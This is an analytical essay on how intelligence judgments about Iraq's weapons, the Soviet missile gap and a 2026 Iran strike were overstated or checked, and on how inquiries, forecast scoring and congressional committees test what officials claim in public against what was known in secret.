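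The estimate also said that Iraq had probably stocked between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it added in the year before the estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee traced this claim to an earlier assessment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002, which was itself based on sightings of a particular kind of tanker truck. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) points out that such trucks could also be there for fire control. *Analysts and Policymakers* (Patricia Wald, 2006) adds that some of the apparent increase in activity probably appeared because satellites had started photographing the sites more often.

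The committee called this problem "layering", meaning that analysts build one judgment on another without carrying forward the uncertainty in the earlier ones. Suppose a conclusion depends on three inferences in a row, each with a 70% chance of being right if the one before it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. An analyst with no other evidence should therefore report that the conclusion is probably false, even though each step was likely given the one before.

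The claim that Iraq made biological weapons in mobile plants relied on one man, an Iraqi engineer and defector known as Curveball. He told German intelligence that he had worked on a project to build seven such plants. The Germans would not let American officers question him. He spoke in English and Arabic, and his statements were translated into another language and then back into English before they reached American analysts. The only American intelligence official who met him before the war found him badly hung over and worried that Curveball had a drinking problem. A State Department analyst told the committee that without Curveball, analysts could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for a mobile program and was trying to buy components for it.

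CIA analysts thought satellite images corroborated his story because they could find the sites and buildings he described, though they could not find any of the plants. The buildings were weak evidence, since a man who knew the sites could describe them accurately and still lie about what was inside.

### How the Senate committee tested the estimate

The Senate Intelligence Committee began its formal review in June 2003. The agencies sent it about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports. Its staff, many of them former intelligence analysts, checked each judgment against the reports behind it and asked for more support where they found too little. They tried to ignore what troops had since found in Iraq and judge the work on what analysts could have known at the time. Over 12 months they made almost 100 requests for further material, received more than 30,000 pages in response and interviewed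 more than 200 people.

In October 2003 the staff also asked for any intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions, such as reports that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program. The agencies replied that they were working on it and had meanwhile found six more volumes of material supporting their assessments. They delivered the contradicting evidence in late November. This request is worth copying because an investigator who asks only for the evidence supporting a claim will miss the evidence against it. Its weakness is that it relied on the agencies under review to find that evidence.

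The White House refused to let the committee see the President's Daily Briefs, the short intelligence summaries he received each morning. Without them, the committee said, it could not fully determine whether the agencies had properly passed their judgments to policymakers. Tenet also refused to hand over drafts of the estimate's section on biological weapons. The committee postponed its comparison of officials' public statements with the intelligence, and published it in 2008. The Heritage Foundation complained that the senators did not examine how well their own committee had done its job before the war.

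The report concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. It attributed this to a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programs. Analysts and collectors assumed that informants who denied this were lying or ignorant, and valued those who reported weapons. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of biological weapons work at a suspect vaccine institute, analysts explained this by the inspectors' inexperience. An inspection can't test whether weapons exist if analysts will conclude that they do whatever the inspectors find.

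### Silberman-Robb, Butler and the question of pressure

President Bush appointed his own commission in February 2004, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. By then investigators had searched Iraq, and the WMD Commission's *Case Study* said of the estimate's main claims, "These assessments were all wrong." It agreed with the Senate committee on the causes. Analysts had begun with a reasonable suspicion, based on Saddam Hussein's past weapons and lies, and then in effect demanded proof that he did not have weapons. Wald, a retired judge who sat on the commission, adds that nobody seriously considered what now looks like the truth, that Saddam had destroyed the weapons but may have wanted his neighbors to think he still had them.

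A small group of commissioners did see the daily briefs. Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, recount that Silberman had promised to resign if the government denied any of the commission's requests. When it resisted this request, he invoked the promise, and the group got access. They found a problem that the Senate committee could not have found. The briefs were too short to include doubts, and a series of daily items on the same subject looked like growing confirmation even when they all came from a single source.

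A separate British review, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. It also found that human sources were poorly checked and that judgments were stated with more certainty than the evidence supported, but it found no deliberate distortion. In September 2002, the defense intelligence staff's specialists on chemical and biological weapons, led by Brian Jones, had objected that claims about Iraq's weapons were too strong. Their superiors told them that a new report, too sensitive for them to see, settled the matter. Butler concluded that experts should have seen it. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer trusted the source. The Federation of American Scientists, discussing Jones's memoir *Failing Intelligence*, says his attempts to register his skepticism mostly failed.

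All three inquiries rejected the accusation that politicians had made analysts change their findings. The WMD Commission reported that every analyst it asked denied this. But Kerr reports that three Democratic senators on the committee saw pressure in officials' confident public statements before the estimate and in their repeated requests for analysts to revise their judgments. A leaked British memo from July 2002 recorded the head of MI6 saying, after a visit to Washington, that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed" around the policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004), the sudden hardening of the agencies' views in October 2002 suggested undue influence but did not prove it.

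The most telling evidence comes from inside the Energy Department. Wald quotes an explanation the commission heard for the department's vote on Iraq's nuclear program: it "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not rebuilding the program. The inquiries were probably right that no official ordered analysts to change a conclusion, but experts who can see which answer their government wants may hold back an objection without being threatened or asked. The American inquiries were also badly placed to settle the wider dispute, because the White House had confined the commission to the agencies' performance and the Senate committee had postponed the question of what policymakers did with the intelligence.

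### The missile gap

An earlier American error about a rival's secret weapons ended much better. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were making missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence agencies judged in a national estimate that the Soviets could have 100 of these missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962, far more than the United States expected to have. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

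The estimates described how many missiles Soviet industry could build, because analysts had little evidence of how many it was building. American U-2 spy planes found hardly any missile sites, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the Air Force argued that the missiles were somewhere else. The Air Force also wanted money for more missiles of its own, and its estimates were consistently the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave much lower ones. Each service could defend its estimate because nobody had the evidence to refute it.

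A new satellite program, Corona, produced that evidence. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and later missions covered most of the places where the missiles could have been. In June 1961 the agencies still thought the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers for these missiles. By September they had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, but only about four launchers were actually operational.

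The photographs settled the question because they did not depend on Khrushchev's boasts or on any service's assumptions about Soviet factories. Early Soviet missiles were also enormous and needed large launch sites near railways, so a clear picture of an empty area was evidence against the missile gap. Much of what the agencies were looking for in Iraq could fit inside a truck or an ordinary vaccine factory, so a photograph that showed no weapons proved less. In Iraq, inspectors on the ground could have done what Corona did if analysts had been willing to give weight to their findings. An AI developer who justifies haste by citing a competitor's secret progress is making a claim like the missile gap, and outsiders would need a similarly independent way to check it.

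### Team B

By the mid-1970s some critics thought the agencies were now underestimating the Soviet Union. In 1976 the CIA director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels read the secret evidence and write competing assessments. The two panels on technical subjects, air defense and missile accuracy, caused little controversy. The third, led by the historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims and became known as Team B. Its organizers chose members who already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the CIA did.

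Team B accused the CIA of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The challenge was fair, but Team B's own reasoning was often worse. When it found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting submarines without sound, it suggested they might have deployed one without the United States noticing. It also predicted they might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they had. Its conclusions leaked to the press within weeks and strengthened the campaign for higher military spending. In 1978 a Senate review criticized the panel for its narrow range of views. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's own estimates from that period had overstated how fast Soviet forces were modernizing.

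Outsiders with full access to the evidence can therefore make a judgment worse if their organizers want a particular answer. The CIA made a similar mistake on a smaller scale in June 2002, with a paper on Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. A senior official told the Senate Intelligence Committee that she had asked the writers to stretch the evidence as far as it would go. Nobody asked for a paper that stretched it the other way. The paper called its approach "purposefully aggressive", but the CIA's regional analysts did not think it properly explained their disagreement.

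### Standards, dissents and red teams

Congress and the agencies tightened the rules after the intelligence failures on Iraq. A 2004 law required the new director of national intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis and make someone responsible for checking the quality of analysts' work. The director's analytic standards, first issued in 2007, require analysts to describe how reliable their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. In the 2015 version, "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

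Without shared definitions, readers can misunderstand how likely a writer thinks something is. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, military planners put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance". *Value of Precision* (2017) recounts that the general who wrote this meant "not too good", while Kennedy took it as encouragement.

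Rules like these help only if someone enforces them. In the years before the war, the CIA was training new analysts to question assumptions and add suitable caveats, but the Senate committee thought that challenging one another was the first thing they forgot. The WMD Commission also found no uniform rule requiring agencies to recall or correct their reports when a source turns out to be a fabricator. In May 2002 the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that another source on mobile laboratories was unreliable and had invented some of his information, yet the October estimate still cited him.

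Recorded dissent did better than any other safeguard in 2002. The State Department's bureau wrote in the estimate that the evidence did not add up to a compelling case, and it was right. John McLaughlin, Tenet's deputy, later said that anyone who read the whole document would have found plenty to debate, though few legislators read it all. But dissents can also be left out of what the president receives. In December 2002 the CIA sent him a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's weapons declaration that omitted the State and Energy departments' views on the tubes, and neither department had a chance to review the draft. Whenever officials repeat a judgment, they should include any dissent from it and say who the dissenters are and what they know. Wald doubts that "one agency, one vote" makes sense when one agency is the main authority on the subject.

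A red team is a group whose job is to attack a conclusion. The agencies had procedures for using one in 2002 but didn't, because nobody saw the need. The cases of Team B and the CIA's contractors suggest that a useful red team should include people who disagree with one another, see all the agencies' evidence, talk to the dissenters, and look for errors in both directions. There is much less evidence on how often red teams improve real intelligence judgments, because agencies rarely publish the results.

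### Keeping score

Agencies could also check how often their past judgments came true. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) did this for 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. The analysts had attached probabilities to their forecasts in internal drafts, but the finished reports omitted them. Two outside experts judged which of the forecast events had happened.

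The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability the analyst gave, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the sum if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower scores are better and confident errors raise the score most. Over 1,514 forecasts the Canadians scored 0.074. Someone who always gave the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. In 94% of cases, the analyst gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that did not.

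When these analysts erred, they were usually too cautious, especially on difficult or important questions. Mandel and Barnes found that making the forecasts more extreme, for example by treating 75% as 90%, brought them much closer to reality. They warn other agencies not to copy this without first studying their own records. The warning matters because the same adjustment would have made the 2002 estimate even worse.

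The 1,514 forecasts were fewer than half of the 3,881 judgments in the reports. The rest included explanations of events, conditional forecasts, and statements too vague to score. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% guesses raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, converted 2,013 forecasts made in words such as "likely" into numbers and again found good accuracy but too much caution. Analysts did as well on the reports' key judgments as on the rest, which counts against the idea that they did well by picking easy questions.

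Neither study shows that scoring forecasts makes analysts more accurate, since the researchers graded the forecasts afterwards. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) comes closer to showing what improves accuracy. In a two-year tournament, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events, and those who were trained in probability or discussed their reasoning in a team tended to be more accurate. But they were volunteers forecasting public events, and they did not have to judge whether a secret source such as Curveball was reliable.

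Vague language also makes methods harder to compare. To test a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies against ordinary intelligence reports, researchers had to ask analysts what probabilities the reports implied. A commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, points out that the answers closely followed the analysts' own opinions, so the comparison may have been a poor test of the reports.

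Scoring would have been only a partial defense in 2002. Most of the estimate's important claims were about what Iraq already had, and no later event would automatically have proved them wrong. A good average score also does not protect a government from one disastrous mistake. Wald therefore suggests that the certainty analysts require should depend on how policymakers will use a judgment. The evidence on the tubes was good enough to justify sending inspectors to the rocket factory, but it would have had to be far stronger to justify a war.

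## Comparing what was said in public with what was known in secret

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies produced a secret National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Americans could not read it, but they could listen to officials' speeches and read an unclassified White Paper that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, published on October 4, three days after the estimate. Someone with access to both the secret and the public versions can check whether they match. That check doesn't show whether the agencies were right, since an official can repeat a bad estimate accurately or exaggerate a good one.

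### How to run the comparison

The auditor first lists each public claim with its speaker and date, splitting up any sentence that makes several. The auditor then finds the secret judgment that was current on each claim's date. For example, *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, 2008), a partisan collection of quotations, includes national security adviser Condoleezza Rice's statement to CNN on September 8, 2002, that Iraq was receiving aluminum tubes "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The national estimate did not exist until three weeks later, so it would be unfair to judge Rice by it. The auditor would instead use the papers in which the CIA and the Energy Department had disagreed about the tubes since April 2001.

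The next step is to compare the two versions for what they assert, how certain they sound and whether they mention any disagreement. Rice's claim was close to the CIA's view, but a viewer could not have learned from it that the government's centrifuge experts thought otherwise. Finally, the auditor gives each claim one of four verdicts:

- Supported: the secret judgment made the same assertion with about the same confidence.
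- Overstated: the secret judgment pointed the same way, but the public claim was more certain or more specific, or left out an important doubt or dissent.
- Contradicted: the secret judgment pointed the other way.
- Without basis: no secret judgment or report backed the claim.

Rice's claim was overstated. That does not make it a lie, because she may not have known about the Energy Department's objection.

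### The White Paper beside the estimate

In its 2004 report, the Senate Intelligence Committee printed the main passages of the estimate and the White Paper side by side. The last column below applies the four verdicts to passages the committee compared.

| Subject | Secret estimate | White Paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological program | "We judge that all key aspects" are active | "All key aspects" are active | Overstated: a judgment became a fact |
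| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" | Overstated, for the same reason |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information", but probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" | Overstated: the admission of ignorance disappeared |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies think they are for centrifuges; the Energy Department thinks they probably are not | "Most intelligence specialists" think they are for centrifuges, but "some" think they are for conventional weapons | Overstated: readers could not tell who disagreed |
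| Drones | Probably for biological weapons; Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological weapons | Overstated: the Air Force's view disappeared |
| Biological attack on the United States | Iraq would attempt one if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, or possibly for revenge | Iraq could deliver the weapons, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" | Overstated: the conditions disappeared |
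| Possession | "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" | The same words | Supported, but false |

Officials copied the sentence about possession faithfully from the estimate into the White Paper, so comparing the two documents would not have revealed the error, which could only have been found by testing the estimate itself.

The intelligence officer who oversaw the White Paper told the committee's staff that he had asked the writers to avoid "we" only for style. He did not know whether the paper would name the intelligence agencies as its author, and if it didn't, "we" would refer to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" was enough to show readers that they were reading judgments. His account is believable because he had sent the drafter a note about this in May, months before the estimate, but it explains only some of the changes. In a 1998 white paper on Iraq, the agencies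 used "we" just once and still expressed doubt, with phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests". The writers in 2002 could likewise have written that *there was* little specific information on the chemical stockpile, but they cut the whole admission. Replacing the range of 100 to 500 tons with "a few hundred" also hid some doubt, because readers could see from such a wide range how little the analysts knew.

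Officials gave a security reason for not naming the agencies that disagreed about the tubes. If Iraq learned that an American agency thought the tubes were for rockets, it would know this was a believable cover story and could use it even if it was building centrifuges. The argument is weaker because readers of the White Paper already knew that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, and Iraq had declared similar tubes for its rockets years earlier. Naming the Energy Department would mainly have revealed that the doubters were the centrifuge experts. Iraq might have made some use of that, but Americans needed to know it to judge how much weight to give the majority view.

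Nobody has offered a comparable reason for adding the words about the US homeland. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* quotes a committee aide who said that Tenet and the official in charge of the estimate "did not know and could not explain" who had inserted them. The addition is especially odd because the White Paper was supposed to cover only which weapons Iraq had. For that reason, its writers left out the estimate's section on when Iraq might use them, which contained the conditions for an attack on the United States, but the paper still mentioned such an attack.

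The committee concluded that removing the caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public" (Conclusion 85). It criticized the White Paper for not naming the dissenting agencies, since they were the leading experts in both disputes. It also criticized the paper for leaving out the Air Force's dissent on drones entirely (Conclusion 86). Finally, it concluded that the White Paper conveyed a level of threat to the US homeland inconsistent with the estimate (Conclusion 87).

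The larger changes from the estimate to the White Paper all made Iraq look more dangerous or the agencies more certain. Editing for style or secrecy should sometimes make a text less alarming, and some smaller changes did. The White Paper put "probably" in front of the list of chemical agents, and it called the tubes a "significant concern" where the estimate had cited "compelling evidence". Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, was therefore almost right to say that the changes "broke all in one direction". The Carnegie Endowment (2004) had already noticed this pattern when it compared the White Paper with the parts of the estimate that were public by then.

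An auditor should also ask for the drafts. Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, published a draft of the White Paper from July 2002, two months before senators requested the estimate it supposedly summarized. The draft already contained much of the argument, and later changes added or sharpened accusations. Prados also found that the changes closely followed comments from the Pentagon's policy office, and concluded that the campaign for war had come before the analysis. In the Senate committee's more innocent account, National Security Council officials had asked for a public paper in May, the work dragged on, and in September the writers borrowed the estimate's key judgments because their own summary was weak. The resemblance to the Pentagon's comments is suspicious, but it doesn't establish who made the changes or why.

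### The British dossier and the 45-minute claim

Tony Blair's government published its own dossier on September 24, 2002. According to Prados, it too had become more alarming since a draft dated June 20. Its most famous claim was that Iraq's forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

Intelligence officials understood the 45-minute claim to refer to battlefield munitions, such as mortar shells, which could not reach another country from deep inside Iraq. The dossier did not explain that, and some newspapers reported that British forces in Cyprus were 45 minutes from attack. Lord Butler's 2004 review concluded that the claim should not have appeared without a statement of what it referred to. Blair told Parliament that when members voted for war in March 2003, he had not known the claim referred only to battlefield weapons.

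Someone comparing only the words might have let this claim pass, because the secret assessment also referred to munitions being ready for firing within 45 minutes. An auditor therefore has to check whether an ordinary reader would take a public claim to mean what the people who wrote the secret version meant.

### The five speeches

The Senate Intelligence Committee put off its study of officials' statements in 2004 and took four more years to finish it. Crail, in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, describes long disputes over the study's scope and access to documents and witnesses. In November 2005 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, used a rare procedure to force the chamber into closed session to speed up the work. The committee published *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* on June 5, 2008, more than five years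 after the invasion.

The committee focused on five speeches: one by Vice President Dick Cheney in August 2002, three by President Bush between September 2002 and January 2003, and Secretary of State Colin Powell's presentation to the UN Security Council in February 2003. It also examined other statements senior officials made in the same period. Its staff compared these with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before March 19, 2003, and the committee reached 16 conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reported that each section of the committee's report listed up to 20 claims and then gave a general verdict on them.

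The committee found that the intelligence supported many of the administration's public claims. When Bush said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, he was repeating what the agencies had told him, so the committee called such statements substantiated even though they were wrong. The administration's claims about a nuclear program matched the view of some agencies but did not convey the dispute among them. When Cheney said in August 2002 that Saddam Hussein had resumed his efforts to acquire nuclear weapons, the State Department's intelligence bureau was already challenging that view.

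Other claims had much less support. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told a House committee that many Iraqi weapons sites were "underground and deeply buried", beyond the reach of air strikes. Senator Ron Wyden responds in the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney* that many analysts suspected such sites existed, but no intelligence agency claimed to know where they were or was even certain they existed. The Senate committee also found no adequate support for suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. The training claim depended on a source the agencies soon discredited. Cheney had repeatedly mentioned a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, but the agencies never confirmed that it took place.

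The committee described only one claim as contradicted: Bush and Cheney's suggestion that Saddam was prepared to give his weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States. That claim was central to the case for war, because without it an American could believe everything said about Iraq's stockpiles and still think that Saddam would keep the weapons for his own defense.

Cheney's prediction that Iraqis would greet American troops as liberators also conflicted with warnings from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency that the troops would face serious resistance. The committee added that there were few intelligence papers on postwar Iraq before January 2003, because senior officials had not asked for them. This is a weakness in the whole method, because an auditor is unlikely to find intelligence that contradicts an official who never asked the agencies the question.

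A public statement can also match a secret judgment that is out of date. UN inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections in Iraq between November 2002 and February 2003. Crail reports that neither the agencies nor the administration seems to have revised the October estimate in response, and that the committee did not compare officials' claims with the inspectors' findings. A statement made in March 2003 could therefore count as substantiated because it matched an estimate that predated the inspections. An auditor should record how old each secret judgment was and what officials had learned since.

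The committee adopted the report by 10 votes to 5, with two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, joining the Democrats. Christopher Bond, the committee's senior Republican, and three colleagues objected that the majority had refused to examine statements in which the Clinton administration and Democratic legislators, including Hillary Clinton and Rockefeller, had also described Iraq as a serious threat. In his Senate speech *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, Rockefeller (2008), the committee's chairman, replied that the president and his advisers were the ones pushing for an invasion. He added that legislators did not see raw intelligence or the daily briefings and received the estimate only three days before the expected vote.

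This is a good reason to start with the executive branch, but a weak one for leaving legislators out. The committee could have judged each senator against what that senator had been able to read. Bond's group also complained that the officials had no chance to respond, and on this point it had the better argument. The auditors had compared the speeches with finished papers, but an official might have relied on a raw report or something an analyst said in a briefing, and the auditors could easily have asked.

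Rockefeller told the Senate that the committee had not judged why officials made unsupported statements. Yet he said publicly that the administration had led the country to war "under false pretenses". That is a claim about motive, which comparing texts cannot prove. The committee did not call for any sanction or further investigation.

### Selective disclosure

A claim can match a declassified document and still mislead if officials chose that document through selective disclosure. Dudding (2021), in *Spinning Secrets*, argues that presidents often disclose selectively and that this warps both public opinion and policy. Comparing an official's words with the released pages won't reveal the problem, so the auditor also has to ask what else the agencies had on the same question at the time.

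In September 2002, Cheney said that some of the intelligence on Iraq was public and that he hoped more would be. The public heard Iraqi exiles' stories about hidden weapons. But Prados writes that the CIA had also secretly approached Iraqi scientists, who denied that the weapons existed, and that the agencies largely discounted their denials.

The administration continued to control what the public could read after the invasion. The White House approved the release of the estimate's key judgments only in July 2003, during a controversy over Bush's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. According to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004), the copy the CIA released in June 2004 had text on only 14 of its 93 pages, although Tenet and other officials had discussed the estimate in public. Senators later asked a federal declassification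 board to examine whether the government had kept too much of two other reports on Iraq secret. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the board said it could not begin without the president's approval.

Selective disclosure can also serve the public well. Starting in the fall of 2021, as TIME describes, the White House worked with intelligence leaders to release selected secret details of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. Those details supported a prediction that the public would soon be able to check, and Russia invaded the following February. The public had no comparable way to check the claim that Iraq was hiding weapons by a certain date, and Americans learned that it was false only after their troops had occupied the country.

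### Whether people trust secret information more

Officials who cite secret evidence may gain credibility from the secrecy itself. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments that tested this. In the first, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave secret information more weight than public information.

Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, that took opposite sides on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as previously classified and which as always public. Schneier's *Secret Information Is More Trusted* quotes their finding that most people thought whichever paper was described as previously classified was more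 accurate and better reasoned. Since the researchers switched the descriptions between the same two texts, the difference must have come from the description. The third experiment used a National Security Council document and also tested whether secrecy made people rate a policy recommendation more favorably.

The effect on ratings was small. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) reports average quality ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information, on a scale from 1 to 11. The gap of 0.53 points is about 5% of the scale's range and would probably not turn many opponents of a war into supporters. But these participants could read the papers and judge the reasoning, while people listening to a president usually have only his word that the evidence is good. The experiments don't show whether the effect would be larger for those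 listeners, or whether it would vanish among those who distrust the president.

Trusting secret information is sometimes reasonable, because some of it is better than what is public. It becomes risky when the person making the argument also decides what is secret and which parts to reveal. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) studied such partial disclosure in two national survey experiments and concluded that information from unnamed officials can raise support for military force because people take it as a sign that the policy will succeed. If so, a leak can help an administration win support for a war without improving the evidence for it.

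### The Iran war of 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In a video that morning, President Trump said his objective was to defend Americans by "eliminating imminent threats from the Iranian regime" (Wendler, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner says he saw 'no intelligence' of imminent threat*). The administration also spoke of an imminent nuclear threat. Outsiders could begin to check this less than three weeks later, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released her prepared statement before testifying at a public Senate hearing on March 18.

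In that statement she wrote that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium since American forces bombed its nuclear sites the previous summer. She did not read this out. Instead she told the senators that Iran was "trying to recover" from the "severe damage" of the bombing, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gabbard tells senators Iranian regime is degraded but still intact* (2026) reported. Both statements could be true, since a country can repair buildings without installing new centrifuges. But anyone who only heard her would probably have concluded that the nuclear program was coming back, the opposite of what a reader of the written version would have concluded. When Senator Mark Warner asked about the change, Gabbard said she had skipped parts because time was running long. Warner accused her of leaving out what contradicted the president. She later confirmed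 to Senator Jon Ossoff that the written text reflected the agencies' assessment.

Ossoff then asked whether the agencies had judged that Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard replied that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent, and when Ossoff repeated the question she said this was "not the intelligence community's responsibility" (quoted word for word in Jacobson, 2026, *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats*). The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, had made the same argument the day before. She wrote that the Constitution and the voters had given this decision to the president, and that he had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran meant to strike first.

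Which of the four verdicts applies depends on the part of the administration's case. The claim that Iran threatened American interests was well supported, and neither Warner nor the specialists whom Jacobson consulted denied it. The only public agency judgment contradicted the claim of an imminent nuclear threat. Gabbard's written statement said that Iran had not tried to restore enrichment since the bombing, a period that included the day the war began, and a country that is not trying to restore enrichment is unlikely to be close to having a bomb. The administration could still have had other evidence, such as signs of a hidden stock of material, but it did not produce any at the hearing.

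Leavitt's claim that Iran was about to attack first is harder to classify. Warner, whose position gave him access to highly sensitive intelligence, said he had seen nothing to suggest that Iran was on the verge of a preemptive strike. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the reason for acting was that Israel had already decided to attack, and Iran would have retaliated against American forces in the region. If Trump meant that threat, he could have expected Iranian missiles even if Warner was right about the intelligence. An auditor would have to treat the threat of retaliation as a separate claim, because it depended on what Israel did. Senator Tom Cotton, the committee's Republican chairman, argued that Trump was right to act before Iran developed intercontinental missiles. That argument concerns a future threat and does not require an imminent one.

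The administration's reply about imminence is partly right, because presidents decide whether a danger justifies force and may overrule their analysts. But whether Iran was preparing to attack, how soon and with what weapons are questions of fact. Stephen Marrin, who directs an intelligence analysis program at James Madison University, told Jacobson that answering them is "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility. If a threat is imminent whenever the president says so, no evidence could show the claim to be false.

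A senator could avoid the word by asking how likely the agencies thought it was, on February 27, that Iran would attack Americans within 30 days if neither the United States nor Israel struck first. The agencies could give that forecast, in a closed session if necessary, without telling the president what to do about it.

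## Briefing legislators who cannot speak about what they hear

A senator who hears a secret forecast in a closed session cannot repeat it to voters, and often not to most other senators. The briefing can still check the executive if those who hear it understand it and can act on it. Congress has had permanent committees for this purpose only since 1976.

### How the committees began

For the CIA's first quarter century, a few senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees supervised it, and they asked very little. Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of those members, said in 1956 that he would rather not have information on some subjects. *Congress and Oppositional Oversight* (Lester, 2015) quotes William Colby, who ran the agency from 1973 to 1976, on the old tradition "that you don't ask". Colby thought the CIA had overstepped in a few cases "largely because no one was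 watching".

In December 1974 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists inside the United States, and both houses of Congress opened investigations. Frank Church's Senate committee examined assassination plots, the opening of Americans' mail and the FBI's campaign against Martin Luther King Jr., and it published most of what it found. Otis Pike's House committee looked at how much intelligence cost and how often it had failed. Pike fought the White House over documents, and in January 1976 the House voted not to publish his report without the president's approval. Someone leaked it anyway, and the Village Voice, a New York newspaper, printed long extracts. Opponents of sharing secrets with Congress could cite that leak for years.

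The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. The president must keep both "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including failures, illegal acts and significant activities still being planned. DeVine describes the directive that sets the procedure for reporting everything except covert action. An agency should generally notify the committees within 14 days of deciding that an activity is reportable, and explain in writing what it is and why it matters. Reportable activities include a very different way of collecting intelligence, or an operation that could foreseeably lead to deaths. The 14 days start only when the agency makes that decision, so an agency that takes months to decide is not technically late.

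Agencies must also give the committees the material they ask for, but with "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, a phrase agencies can cite when they refuse. The law also states that an intelligence activity can start without the committees' approval, so a member who hears about a program in advance can object but has no vote on it.

### What a member can do with a secret

The US Constitution protects legislators, unlike other people with access to secrets, from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and the Supreme Court held that this was protected. But the Senate can expel members who reveal secrets or remove them from committees, and officials will probably stop sharing secrets with them.

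Senate rules also let the intelligence committee vote to publish classified information. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide in closed session. The Senate has never used this rule to override a president. Legislators can also disclose selectively. In 2018 the House committee used a similar rule to release a Republican memo accusing the FBI of misusing its surveillance powers against a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, and the Democrats' reply came out three weeks later with passages removed.

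Congress can refuse to pay for a program, as it did in December 1975 when the Senate voted to stop secret aid to factions in Angola's civil war. The press had already exposed that aid, so senators could argue about it openly. It is much harder to build a majority against a program that most members have never heard of.

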